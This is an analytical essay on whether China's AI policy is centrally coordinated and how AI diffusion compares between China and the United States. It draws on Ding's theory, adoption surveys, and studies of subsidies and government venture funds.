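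The computing network is the most centralised part of the policy. In 2022 the NDRC launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a plan for eight national hubs containing ten clusters of data centres. The programme is meant to connect the coastal cities, where most demand for computing is, with western provinces that have cheap power and land, so that a start-up in Shanghai can, in principle, train its model in Inner Mongolia.

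By the end of March 2026, China had 1.88 million petaflops of computing capacity designed for AI, according to CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster. A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second. More than 80% of the capacity was in the eight hubs, and about 72% of the total was connected to a national monitoring and dispatch platform. The platform allows officials to see connected capacity and direct work to it, but the 72% figure does not measure how much work the platform moves between regions.

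Some of the specialisation within the network happened without orders. Guizhou, a poor and mountainous province with no major model developer, now has more than 50 data centres because it has cheap hydroelectric power and a mild climate. American Affairs credits central planning with making western provinces specialise, but also says that the provinces with specialised roles followed their natural advantages without instructions from Beijing. Both can be true if the NDRC chose places that already suited data centres. Cities also have their own schemes, such as Chongqing's, which encourages companies to build computing centres in Xinjiang, more than a thousand kilometres away, and send the capacity back to the city.

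National standards allow these separate investments to work together. The Five-Year Plan includes common rules for pooling computing resources and connecting them to the network. In March 2026 the industry ministry set up a technical committee for humanoid robots and released the first national system of standards for them. Common standards can help manufacturers make compatible parts, though small developers may face months of paperwork.

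Registration gives the centre more direct control. A March 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms introduced a mandatory registry, which regulators later adapted for generative AI. Singer and Sheehan counted 64 generative AI services filed with the Cyberspace Administration in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The administration's staff test, among other things, how reliably a model gives acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions. Local governments treat registrations as a measure of success. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission, for example, listed the city's 137 registered models among its achievements. In the Five-Year Plan, the government promises to strengthen registration and security assessment further.

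### DeepSeek and the other leading labs

DeepSeek is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that the state directs Chinese AI. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a private hedge fund. The national AI fund was created in January 2025, the same month DeepSeek released its R1 model, so it cannot have paid for R1's development. Local compute vouchers were available by then, but they are too small to finance a model of that size.

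The state helped create the conditions in which DeepSeek could grow. Hangzhou, its home city, draws much of its technical talent from Zhejiang University. Regulation and censorship had also shielded Chinese internet companies from major Western competitors as they developed. Many companies had these advantages, so they do not explain why a little-known firm succeeded ahead of larger ones. Charles Sun of Yale argued in the DigiChina forum that DeepSeek's open release was a commercial bet, since it can make sense to give models away and compete on efficiency when computing power is scarce. The choice also happened to suit Beijing's support for open source.

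The state became much more involved in DeepSeek after the company succeeded. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that authorities in Zhejiang began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and told headhunters to stop approaching its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets. State-owned enterprises and local governments also hurried to use DeepSeek's models, partly to show Beijing that they were competent.

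Other leading labs have different relationships with the state:

- **Alibaba** is a private company with its own cloud service, models and chips. Sun says that subsidies for domestic hardware have made this combination cheaper than it would otherwise be, and that Alibaba has shipped hundreds of thousands of its AI chips. The state has also punished the company, with a $2.8 billion fine for monopolistic practices during the technology crackdown that began in 2020.
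- **Zhipu** adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon before the Five-Year Plan was final. Sun's explanation is that compatibility with Chinese hardware had in practice become a condition for winning large public contracts. Zhipu also raised money by listing its shares, as did its competitor MiniMax.
- **Moonshot** has a chief executive who says the company's mission is to reach AGI by scaling up language models, as does Zhipu's, according to American Affairs. AI Plus puts far more weight on applications, so official priorities have not prevented private labs from pursuing a different goal.
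- **China Telecom's AI subsidiary** belongs to a central state-owned enterprise. It raised its first outside capital from four national-level investors, according to Wallstreetcn's *The first central enterprise AI unicorn emerges* (2026).

The state therefore has some influence over what private labs build, mostly through hardware subsidies and public contracts, but much more over where they can sell and whom they can take money from. Beijing did not plan DeepSeek, as the company's origins show, but central coordination does not require such planning. Officials could incorporate DeepSeek into AI Plus because they had not needed to decide in advance which company would succeed.

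### Local governments in the two countries

The contrast with the United States is weaker below the national level. In a study summarised by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026), Lin Zhu, Wilson Wong, Alfred M. Wu and Minqiang Zhu analysed 200 official AI policy documents from 2016 to July 2024, comparing leading regions (California, Virginia, Beijing and Guangdong) with less developed ones (Montana, South Dakota, Qinghai and Ningxia). They read the documents for goals, strategies and the organisations involved, and used computational text analysis to find recurring terms and the links between them.

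National policies differed as expected, with Washington enabling companies and Beijing steering them, but local policies were converging. California and Guangdong both built ties between universities and companies and tried to attract skilled people, while Montana and Qinghai had more modest and general plans. The researchers concluded that a region's wealth and technical capacity mattered more than its political system. They also found that Chinese local governments had more discretion than outsiders often assume.

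*中国人工智能政策关联性及区域差异性研究* (Zhao, 2025) compared 11 central AI policies with 84 local ones and reported that companies had much the same place in every region's policies. It also reported that local governments were moving from leading AI development to guiding it.

Both studies examined what governments wrote, which may differ from what they spent or enforced. The comparison with the United States ends before both the American AI Action Plan and the AI Plus directive. Local governments with similar policies can also have very different relationships with their national governments. American Affairs points out that the United States has no national scheme of compute vouchers and no regular way for a federal priority to set off competition among the states. California may cooperate with its universities much as Guangdong does, but it also writes AI laws that the White House opposes.

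### Fragmented authoritarianism or provincial competition?

The political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg developed the term "fragmented authoritarianism" in the 1980s to describe the Chinese system. The top leadership faces no electoral challenge, but ministries and local governments with their own interests bargain over policy and change it as they carry it out.

AI regulation fits this description well. The science ministry led AI policy after 2017, and the Cyberspace Administration became dominant from 2020. The NDRC gained influence after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which left Chinese companies behind. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration proposed that developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, a standard that Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible. Scholars objected publicly, while Baidu and other companies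 lobbied privately. The final rules, published that July, were softer, and the NDRC was the second agency to sign them.

However, the bargaining took place within limits set from above. The economy was weak, and the leadership wanted Chinese companies to catch up, which strengthened the case for softer rules. Fragmentation also explains less well why so many cities adopted the same tool, the compute voucher, after the NDRC recommended it.

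Provincial competition explains the vouchers, the local funds and Chongqing's decision to exceed the national target, but it is a poor description of model registration or the national computing network, where the centre sets the rules for everyone. Local governments compete in AI largely because Beijing rewards success in it, so competition is one of the ways central coordination works, more than an alternative to it.

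"Centrally coordinated" is the best of the three descriptions if it refers to how policy starts. Beijing can choose a priority and expect ministries, provinces and cities to respond within months. It has had more trouble limiting the response. In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained that local governments kept proposing the same projects in AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and asked, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" Within about six months, Chongqing, Jiangsu and Shandong had published new AI targets.

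## Deployment and diffusion: definitions, and which country is ahead

A hospital that installs a server running DeepSeek's model has *deployed* AI, because it has put an existing system to use in a particular setting. *Invention* came earlier, when researchers worked out how to build such a model. If a few doctors try the system, the hospital has also *adopted* AI, since adoption means any use at all. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through an economy. It depends on how many people, firms and sectors use the technology (breadth) and how much of their work they do with it (intensity).

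A country can lead on adoption but trail on intensity. Suppose two countries have 1,000 workers each. In the first, 600 workers use AI for ten minutes a day, or 6,000 minutes in total. In the second, 300 workers use it for an hour a day, or 18,000 minutes in total. A survey that asked workers whether they used AI would put the first country ahead on adoption, 60% to 30%, even though the second uses AI three times as much. If the second country's 300 users all worked for software companies, its use of AI would be intensive but narrow.

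### Jeffrey Ding's theory

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that great powers rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies than by inventing them first. He told The Wire China, a magazine on China's economy, that such technologies have their full effect only after the industries that adopt them make complementary changes.

Diffusion is slow because it requires complementary changes. When factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric power, they kept the shafts and belts that connected each machine to a central power source, and gained little. Productivity rose after they powered each machine separately and rearranged the factory, as Ding explained in *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, a 2024 EIG podcast interview.

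Ding argues that the country that invents a technology does not keep most of the benefit, because no country can monopolise innovation in a field as broad as electricity or AI and because knowledge crosses borders. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), his testimony to a US Senate committee, he cited an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. If competing countries can draw on much the same inventions, the one that applies them most widely will have faster productivity growth. Over several decades, that can make it the leading economy.

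Ding contrasts this with "leading sector" theory, in which a country dominates a new industry, earns monopoly profits from exports and reinvests them. The two theories interpret the last three industrial revolutions differently:

- **Britain, 1760–1840.** Accounts of Britain's rise often focus on cotton textiles. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding instead credits the gradual spread of iron machinery throughout the British economy. France produced many of the major breakthroughs of the period, but Britain had more people with a working knowledge of applied mechanics.
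- **The United States, 1870–1914.** Germany led in chemistry, and American students went there for their doctorates. American manufacturers were quicker to adopt machine tools that cut parts precisely enough to be interchangeable, and used them for products from sewing machines to bicycles. American universities also trained more mechanical engineers.
- **Japan, 1960–2000.** Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, so leading-sector theory would predict that Japan overtook the United States. It did not. Ding's explanation is that Japanese businesses were slower to adopt computers and had too few software engineers.

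In each case Ding gives most weight to the number of competent engineers. Engineering disciplines standardize the best methods so that ordinary firms can copy them. For AI, his test is how many developers can take an open model, train it further on an industry's data and show how a company could use it.

Ding's cases include a failure as well as two successes, which makes them more persuasive than successes alone. But three cases are too few to separate the effect of engineering skill from that of other differences between the countries. Ding says that income, common technical standards and competition between firms also affect diffusion. He limits the theory to economic growth, and told the Senate committee that being first may matter more for prestige, control of supply chains and military power.

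### China's "diffusion deficit"

Ding says a country has a "diffusion deficit" when it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. To measure China's deficit, he took the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, and sorted its indicators into two groups. For example, he counted the quality of a country's top three universities as innovation capacity and the links between its universities and businesses as diffusion capacity. He then averaged each country's ranks within each group.

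| | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |

The two countries ranked almost level on innovation, but China ranked 20 places below the United States on diffusion. The United States also ranked lower on diffusion than on innovation, though its drop was smaller than China's.

Other figures in the testimony also showed the United States ahead. In 2018, more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. In 2020 and 2021, 159 American universities employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 Chinese ones. Ding chose this low threshold to measure the breadth of AI education.

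All of these data are older than ChatGPT, and most measure the conditions for diffusing AI, not its use. The result also depends on how Ding sorted the indicators. His evidence from 2025 is more direct. Many of the state-owned enterprises and local governments that hurried to use DeepSeek's models bought "all-in-one machines", servers sold with the models already installed. *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, an issue of Ding's ChinAI newsletter, draws on a Chinese trade publication's interviews with sellers of these machines. Only one leading supplier had any repeat business, an order for two machines from a research institute. Many early buyers had paid little attention to the return on their investment. The interviews covered one type of product over a few months, so they cannot show how Chinese firms use AI through online services.

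Ding sees slow implementation in the United States too. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he cited a spring 2024 survey in which only 7% of American respondents used ChatGPT every day. More recently, he told the bank UBS that China has exceptional firms at the frontier, such as DeepSeek, but that Chinese companies are less willing to pay for AI models. He still thinks the United States is better placed to diffuse AI, though he worries that its restrictions on foreign students and cuts to higher education will reduce that advantage.

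### Could AI reward its inventor more than electricity did?

The main objection to applying Ding's theory to AI is that AI may be able to do research. Unlike an electric motor, an AI system might help design its successor. A laboratory with the best model could then use it to extend its lead before competitors had anything as good. RAND, an American research organisation, describes two opposing views of AGI. One is that AGI would spread as earlier technologies did, with rivals investing and imitating until they caught up. The other is that it could let the leader entrench its position permanently.

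In the EIG interview of December 2024, Ding called it reasonable to think that AI might be different because it can improve itself, but he still expected diffusion to take a long time. People would have to monitor and deploy the systems, he said, and organisations would have to adapt to them, as factories did to electricity.

This is a better answer to the claim about how quickly AI will change the whole economy than to the claim about the inventor's advantage, because a laboratory can benefit from its own model without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. AI may also take over some of the monitoring and deployment that Ding expects people to do.

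Software development already shows that AI can spread much faster than electricity did. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, proposed code changes associated with AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. Software development is an easy case for diffusion because programmers already had the equipment and skills they needed. The objection also requires that a laboratory can keep improving its models faster than rivals can copy them, which these figures do not show.

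AI could also make engineering skill less important by letting people give instructions in ordinary language. When the EIG interviewer raised this possibility, Ding agreed that creativity and communication might matter too. If they do matter more, his counts of universities and engineers will be a poorer guide to the spread of AI than they would have been to the spread of electricity.

### What company surveys found

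Surveys of businesses support almost any ranking of the two countries. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares surveys by the software company SAS and the consultancy McKinsey. The Economist's *AI juggernaut* gives figures from another consultancy, Gartner. For American companies alone, Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) compares the Census Bureau's survey with payment records from Ramp, which handles business spending. People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026) reports an official figure for Chinese manufacturers.

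| Source and date | China | United States | Who or what was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, June 2024 | about 8% | no figure | Firms in Greater China using generative AI |
| SAS, July 2024 | 83% | 65% | Organisations using generative AI |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | 56% | 57% | Respondents in Greater China and North America |
| Census Bureau, to 3 May 2026 | no figure | 19.8% | Businesses of all kinds that had used AI in the previous two weeks |
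| Official Chinese figure, June 2026 | over 30% | no figure | Manufacturers above a minimum size |
| Ramp, September 2026 | no figure | 55.9% | Ramp's business customers that paid for AI that month |

The SAS survey is the usual evidence that Chinese companies are ahead. It asked organisations whether they used generative AI, so a company with one small trial could count the same as one that had rebuilt its operations around AI. The United States was slightly ahead on full implementation in the same survey. The SAS figure for Chinese firms is also hard to reconcile with Gartner's, which was about a tenth as high in a survey only a month earlier. Gartner's figure then rose to 43% in less than a year.

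McKinsey found almost equal AI use in Greater China (56%) and North America (57%). CSIS describes these figures as shares of organisations, but they appear to be shares of individual respondents who used AI at work. In Greater China, 25% of respondents used AI regularly for work and another 31% used it both for work and privately. The North American figures were 15% and 42%. If the totals do count individuals, the survey provides little evidence of how many companies had adopted AI.

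The newest official figures for AI use by companies, over 30% for China and 19.8% for the United States, do not confirm a Chinese lead because they are not directly comparable. The Chinese figure leaves out small manufacturers and all service companies. The American figure includes small businesses, which use AI less than large ones, and counts only use in the previous two weeks. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) gives the same figure for manufacturers and counts more than 30,000 "basic-level" smart factories. Neither the percentage nor the count measures how much of a factory's work depends on AI.

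Ramp's figure for American companies is almost three times the Census Bureau's. Ramp's customers are not a representative sample, and a payment for an AI product does not prove anyone used it. The figure also leaves out companies that use only free tools. Ding told UBS that he would discount surveys in which companies say they are "using AI", because respondents interpret the question in different ways and exaggerate.

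### How many people use AI

China has many more AI users than the United States, though estimates of the number vary widely. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which publishes official internet statistics, reported more than 700 million users of generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). A year earlier it had reported 515 million, or 36.5% of the population (Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025)). The share is now above 50%. The State Council's 70% target is for smart devices and AI agents, so this share does not measure progress towards it.

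Wang (2026) makes clear in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* that the figure of 700 million generative AI users is an estimate. CNNIC bases its regular statistics on its own surveys, and in its *第54次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2024) it thanks the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration for their guidance. Both bodies have an interest in high adoption.

Microsoft's estimates for China are much lower. In *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), Misra, Wang and colleagues put the number of Chinese users at just over 195 million in mid-2025, about 20% of people aged 15 to 64, compared with about 25% in the United States. CNNIC's count of Chinese users for the same time was 2.6 times as high. The 15.4% for China that CSIS quotes comes from the same Microsoft research, but it averages data going back to late 2024, before DeepSeek's release led to a rapid increase in use.

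The researchers calculate how many Windows users visit AI services on a computer. They adjust for the number of computers in each country, then scale the result up to include phones, assuming the balance between phones and computers is the same for AI as for the internet in general. This method probably misses many Chinese users. Microsoft has limited data from parts of China, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the estimates there are less certain. The list of AI services also leaves out Doubao, which had 382 million monthly users by May 2026, more than any other Chinese AI app, according to TechNode (2026).

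According to Microsoft's latest figures, 33.0% of working-age people in the United States used AI in the second quarter of 2026, the 21st-highest share in the world (IT Home's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026)). This is roughly 73 million people. Even Microsoft's low estimate of the number of users in China a year earlier was more than twice that. It is harder to say which country has the higher rate of use, because CNNIC and Microsoft define and count users differently and CNNIC does not cover the United States.

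Data on how much people use AI are scarcer. TechNode reports an estimate by the research firm QuestMobile that 499 million people in China used stand-alone AI apps each month, opening them an average of 92.7 times for a total of 183 minutes, or about six minutes a day in two-minute sessions. The estimate excludes AI built into phones and other apps, and does not separate work from leisure. People's Daily reports that 76.0% of Chinese users ask AI questions, but only 32.5% use it for work summaries, meeting notes or presentations.

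Promotions may also have increased user numbers. In February 2026, China's market regulator told Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and other companies to control their promotions after a series of expensive giveaways, The Wire China reported. Someone who opens an app to collect a gift may count as a user that month without relying on it.

High consumer use does not contradict Ding's theory. He has long accepted that cheap consumer services, such as mobile payments, can spread very quickly in China. The deficit he describes is among businesses that must pay for AI and change how they work, and CNNIC's total provides little evidence about those businesses.

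### Factory robots and cloud computing

China's lead is clearest in factory robots. CSIS puts the number in operation in 2024 at 2,027,200 in China and 393,700 in the United States, a ratio of more than five to one. Installed robots are also better evidence of lasting investment than survey answers.

But many factory robots repeat a fixed set of movements and use little or no AI. The totals are also not adjusted for China's much larger manufacturing workforce, and they leave out offices, shops and hospitals. They do weaken one part of Ding's earlier argument, because he had named industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt. But he meant adoption rates, and his sources dated from 2019 and 2020.

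The United States is ahead in cloud computing, which lets companies use AI without buying their own servers. CSIS says that China's relatively low use of the cloud makes it harder to upgrade and expand systems. Like robots, cloud services can help AI spread, but their adoption is only an indirect measure of AI use.

### Whose models other countries use

Diffusion can mean how widely AI is used within a country or how widely its companies' models are used abroad. In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute treats these as separate contests and doubts that China is as far ahead in adoption as many people assume.

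Chinese companies lead among open-weight models. Munga (2026) reports in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that developers had uploaded more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Google's models came second with 83,000. These numbers count files, and one developer can upload many that nobody else uses. They also exclude closed models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. This exclusion favours China because American laboratories keep more of their leading models closed.

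Munga writes that many African developers have turned to Chinese open-weight models because the models are affordable and adaptable, but warns against reading this as a preference for China. In Uganda, the developer of Sunflower, a model for several languages, built it on Qwen 3 but chose Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma cost about the same to train, needed less computing power to run and could work on phones. It could also handle speech, which is useful where many people cannot read.

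Developers' choices are weak evidence of how many Africans use AI. Misra and colleagues estimated that only about 6% of working-age people in the group of East African countries that includes Uganda used it. Their data ran to mid-2025 and came mostly from computers, which makes it a poor measure of a region where many people go online by phone.

Chinese models also contribute to AI adoption in the United States. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen in customer service, according to CSIS. This counts as American diffusion if we measure how widely American companies use AI, but as Chinese success if we measure whose models they choose. Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) reports CNNIC's statement that Chinese models held the top six places in a global usage ranking. Such a ranking may reflect heavy use by a few developers, and it cannot show which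 country's economy benefits.

In *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues urge policymakers to look closely at how people actually use these models, and say it is uncertain whether Chinese developers can turn the popularity of their open models into lasting businesses.

### Why the measures disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from who is counted. Adoption rates are usually higher among large manufacturers than among all businesses, and higher among working-age people than in the whole population. Definitions matter just as much, since "using AI" can mean asking a chatbot one question, paying for a monthly subscription or fully automating a process. Use is also growing so quickly that a figure can be out of date within months.

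How data are collected can also favour one country. Microsoft has better data on computers than on phones, and on American services than on Chinese ones, so its figures probably understate China's position. Hugging Face records open models but not closed ones, which understates the US position. Official Chinese figures come from a government that has told its officials to increase adoption, and some surveys come from technology companies and consultancies that sell AI products or advice.

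On present evidence, China is ahead in the number of people who use AI, in factory robots and in modified versions of open models. The United States is ahead in cloud computing and probably in companies' willingness to pay for AI. Neither has a proven lead in how intensively ordinary businesses across the economy use AI, which matters most to Ding's theory. He suggests tracking job advertisements for AI skills and the number of tokens (the small units of text that models process) used in each industry. Token counts can include waste and private use, but they would at least distinguish a company that tried a chatbot once from one that uses AI all day.

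## The argument that central coordination speeds deployment

Supporters of central coordination expect China to spread AI through its businesses at least as quickly as the United States, which Ding doubts. They argue that a company often cannot use AI until other organisations have built or bought something first, and that Beijing is better placed than Washington to get them all to act together.

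A maker of factory robots, for example, cannot cut its prices without large orders, and a car maker will not place a large order until prices fall. Suppliers of motors and sensors hesitate to invest before they know which design will become standard. A government can end the wait by investing in the robot maker, setting a standard and finding the first customers.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

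1. Deploying AI requires complements, such as power, data, standards and early customers, that no single firm will supply.
2. A central authority can supply them together.
3. It can do this without misdirecting so much money that the waste cancels the gain.
4. Countries with central coordination therefore deploy AI faster.

The argument also assumes that companies in less coordinated countries find it harder to get these complements. If large American companies can build their own power plants and buy their own data, the United States might deploy AI just as fast as China, even if all three premises are true of China.

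### Chen and Rithmire's version

The fullest academic statement of the argument is an April 2026 working paper by Hao Chen, a research fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, and Meg Rithmire, a professor at Harvard Business School. According to the HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, they call China's strategy "diffusion-forward". Beijing treats AI as an input to production and prioritizes spreading it through factories, logistics and other physical industries where China already operates on a large scale. They say American AI developed around services, private capital and the pursuit of AGI.

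Chen and Rithmire describe two mechanisms. Central targets "cascade" into instructions for local governments, as with the AI Plus initiative. The state also invests through more than 2,000 government guidance funds, which buy shares in companies that fit official priorities. These funds direct trillions of yuan towards strategic industries such as chips and robotics.

The main example given for this argument is UBTECH, a robot maker from Shenzhen. The city government of Liuzhou, in southern China, invested 200 million yuan in UBTECH to help it join the local car industry's supply chains. The company also received land and had suppliers and industrial customers nearby. Its Liuzhou plant reportedly made its first Walker S2 humanoid robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December.

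That is quick, and a single local government did help to supply several complements at once. But coordination can bring robots to the factory floor sooner without making them useful there. The number measures how many robots the plant made, not how much work they do or whether a car maker would buy them again without official encouragement. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen said that UBTECH had made some progress but still needed much more improvement. Robot hands remain far less dexterous than human ones. Today's leading models also learn mainly from text, whereas a factory robot has to judge distances and anticipate moving objects.

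Chen says deployment on this scale requires central guidance that reaches local governments, state capital for companies that apply AI, large manufacturers willing to try robots and AI agents, and a home market big enough to support rapid sales. Having the best models does not create these conditions. Chen compares Tesla, which arguably has the most advanced self-driving system in the world but needed years of work in its factories and with suppliers to mass-produce competitive electric cars. Tesla is also a private company that organised much of this itself, which counts against the first premise.

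Chen does not advise the United States to copy China's "investor-state", because the United States lacks the institutions that model relies on. Washington could instead use procurement to bring AI into manufacturing and public services, retrain workers and support robotics start-ups. If these measures would work, governments can supply some of the complements without central coordination.

### Electricity and data centres

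China's advantage is easiest to measure in electricity. Klaassen and McDonald (2026) report in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that China generated more than 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than the United States, the European Union and India combined. Chinese demand grew by about 600 terawatt-hours that year, compared with about 130 for American demand.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has set a target of 250 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2033. Running it continuously would take about 2,190 terawatt-hours of electricity a year (250 gigawatts × 8,760 hours). If each country kept growing at its 2024 rate, China would add that much electricity in less than four years and the United States in about 17.

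These figures support the claim that China can supply power, but they are weaker evidence for coordination of AI in particular. The growth came from the whole economy, a year before the AI Plus directive. The extra electricity already had users, so it was not a surplus available for data centres.

Some American data centres, such as the one planned at Savannah River, avoid slow grid connections by generating their own power, so a rich enough firm will sometimes supply this complement alone. Transmission lines fit the first premise better, because many customers share a line and none has a reason to pay for all of it. As far as the Wilson Center could find, Washington's efforts to improve the grid had not shortened waiting times by late August 2026.

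American Affairs observes that the United States has many regulatory barriers to physical building but hesitates to regulate algorithms, while China regulates algorithms and subsidises data centres. Klaassen and McDonald write that Beijing could build the world's largest data centres faster and more cheaply than the United States if it wanted to, but they give no construction times or costs to support this. The regulatory barriers have not deterred American companies, which Chan expected to spend at least a trillion dollars in 2027. Neither that sum nor China's total computing capacity measures how long a data centre takes to build.

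A shortage of advanced chips limits China more than power or land does, and Klaassen and McDonald call semiconductors its principal constraint. A central authority can decide where scarce chips should go. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Matt Sheehan expected AI Plus to be the Party's largest effort to mobilise its limited money, chips and talent for AI, and to direct them towards applications. But allocating chips does not produce more of them. Chinese suppliers' share of the country's AI chip market did rise from less than 10% before the American export controls of 2022 to nearly 50% three years later, according to Chen. Chen attributes this partly to the urgency that the controls created, so Beijing's planning does not explain all of the increase.

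Rules and standards cost less to supply than electric power. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan calls for "sandbox regulation", which lets companies test new products under supervision, and for legislation on "intelligent driving". A contributor to the DigiChina forum cited these provisions as evidence that China promotes new industries through law as well as subsidies. National standards can also divide the world market. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) published a commentary warning that robotics is drifting towards separate American and Chinese blocs, whose different standards could force companies to develop for both in parallel.

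### Government data and new software

For some kinds of AI, the state holds data that companies cannot collect. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) tests whether access to such data helps Chinese facial recognition companies develop commercial products. A company that analyses video for the police can train its software on the footage, then adapt it for customers such as shops.

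The researchers identified 7,837 facial-recognition companies and matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They called a police contract "data-rich" if it came from an area with more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" if it came from an area with fewer. For 387 companies the first such contract was data-rich, and for 532 it was data-scarce. Because every company in the comparison had won a police contract, the researchers could separate the effect of the data from the general benefit of having the state as a customer. In simplified form, their model is:

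*software released = fixed differences between companies + changes common to all companies + effect of any police contract + extra effect of a data-rich contract*

The last term, the effect of government data, came to about 1.9 additional commercial products per company three years after the contract, or 20.2% of the pre-contract level. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products. Companies with data-rich contracts also released 2.9 more products for government use, so serving the state did not crowd out their commercial work.

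The police did not award these contracts at random, and companies that won data-rich ones were older and better funded. But the two groups' output had followed similar paths beforehand, and the result barely changed when the researchers controlled for the companies' earlier output and funding, the contract's value and the area's wealth. A more important limit for the coordination argument is that the study counts registered software, which may have few users. The police bought these systems to monitor people, so the commercial benefit may have been accidental. The state supplied a complement here without needing a plan for AI deployment. Beraja and colleagues add that such policies can infringe privacy and civil liberties, and that giving data to selected companies could discourage new competitors.

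### Do public funds reach the right companies?

Outside AI, Chinese subsidies have often gone to less productive companies. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) examined the direct subsidies that non-financial companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges disclosed from 2007 to 2018. The annual total rose from $4 billion to $29 billion. The paper estimated each company's total-factor productivity, which is higher for a company that sells more than another with the same workforce, assets and materials.

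Less productive companies tended to receive more subsidy money, and their productivity then grew more slowly. The best predictor of a subsidy was a company's size, according to SCCEI's *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?*, a Stanford summary of the research. Subsidies for research or new equipment had no statistically significant positive effect on later productivity growth either, according to the researchers' summary on VoxChina. Employment rose and later fell, possibly because some companies had manipulated their job numbers to win subsidies, SCCEI suggests.

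This evidence applies to AI only by analogy. The sample consists of listed companies, which are usually large and mature, and the analysis leaves out cheap loans, tax relief and other indirect help. The researchers call their analysis "largely descriptive". A company may receive a subsidy because its productivity is already falling, in which case the subsidy did not cause the decline.

The results for AI companies are more encouraging. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,863 government venture capital funds. Much of the money passed through other funds, so the researchers traced it through up to four layers of investment to the companies that received it. Between 2000 and 2023 the government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies. At the time of investment, privately backed companies had produced about three times as much AI software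 as government-backed ones. But by the end of 2023 the government-backed companies had increased their output by around 500%, growing faster than the privately backed ones.

A company that starts small can have a higher growth rate while adding fewer products. Going from two products to 12 is growth of 500%, while going from six to 30 is growth of only 400% but adds more than twice as many products. The privately backed companies still had the larger total output at the end of the period. Beraja, Peng and colleagues present their findings as descriptive, so the investments may not have caused the growth. They also say that more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the cost. Still, the growth is hard to reconcile with the view that officials simply waste money on favoured AI companies.

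The form of support may explain some of the contrast with subsidies. A government fund that owns shares in a company gains when the company grows, whereas a cash subsidy gives the government no such stake. Government funds are also well represented in poorer provinces, some of which have AI companies but almost no private venture capital, so the state supplies funding there that private investors do not. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) found that government funds invest in broadly the same industries as private ones, but more heavily in manufacturing. It links the rise of these funds to a reform of China's budget law, so technology strategy was not the only cause.

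### Do private investors follow the state or avoid it?

State money may attract private investors to AI companies rather than drive them away. Beraja, Peng and colleagues found 4,115 AI companies with both government and private investors, and the government had invested first in about 71% of those founded after 2010. Private funds were more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when the money had come through another fund, and the difference was largest for companies that had produced little software. Private investors therefore seem to treat the government's choice as information, perhaps about which companies will suit future policy.

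Fund managers are less keen on the state as a source of their own capital. *Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2023) reports an experiment with 688 managers of venture capital and private equity funds, run with Zero2IPO, a company that serves China's investment industry. The managers' firms together accounted for nearly $1 trillion, and the response rate was 43%. In 2019 each manager rated 20 profiles of hypothetical investors. The researchers randomly varied the details, including whether the investor had government ties, to isolate the effect of those ties. Managers had a reason to answer honestly because Zero2IPO promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors.

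On average, managers preferred investors without government ties. This preference was strongest among the best-performing private firms and absent among government-owned ones. It was also stronger among managers who focused on new technology than among those in state-dominated industries. In later surveys, managers complained mainly about political interference in investment decisions. They disliked central government agencies most, but were neutral or slightly positive about local governments, which can help young companies with approvals and taxes.

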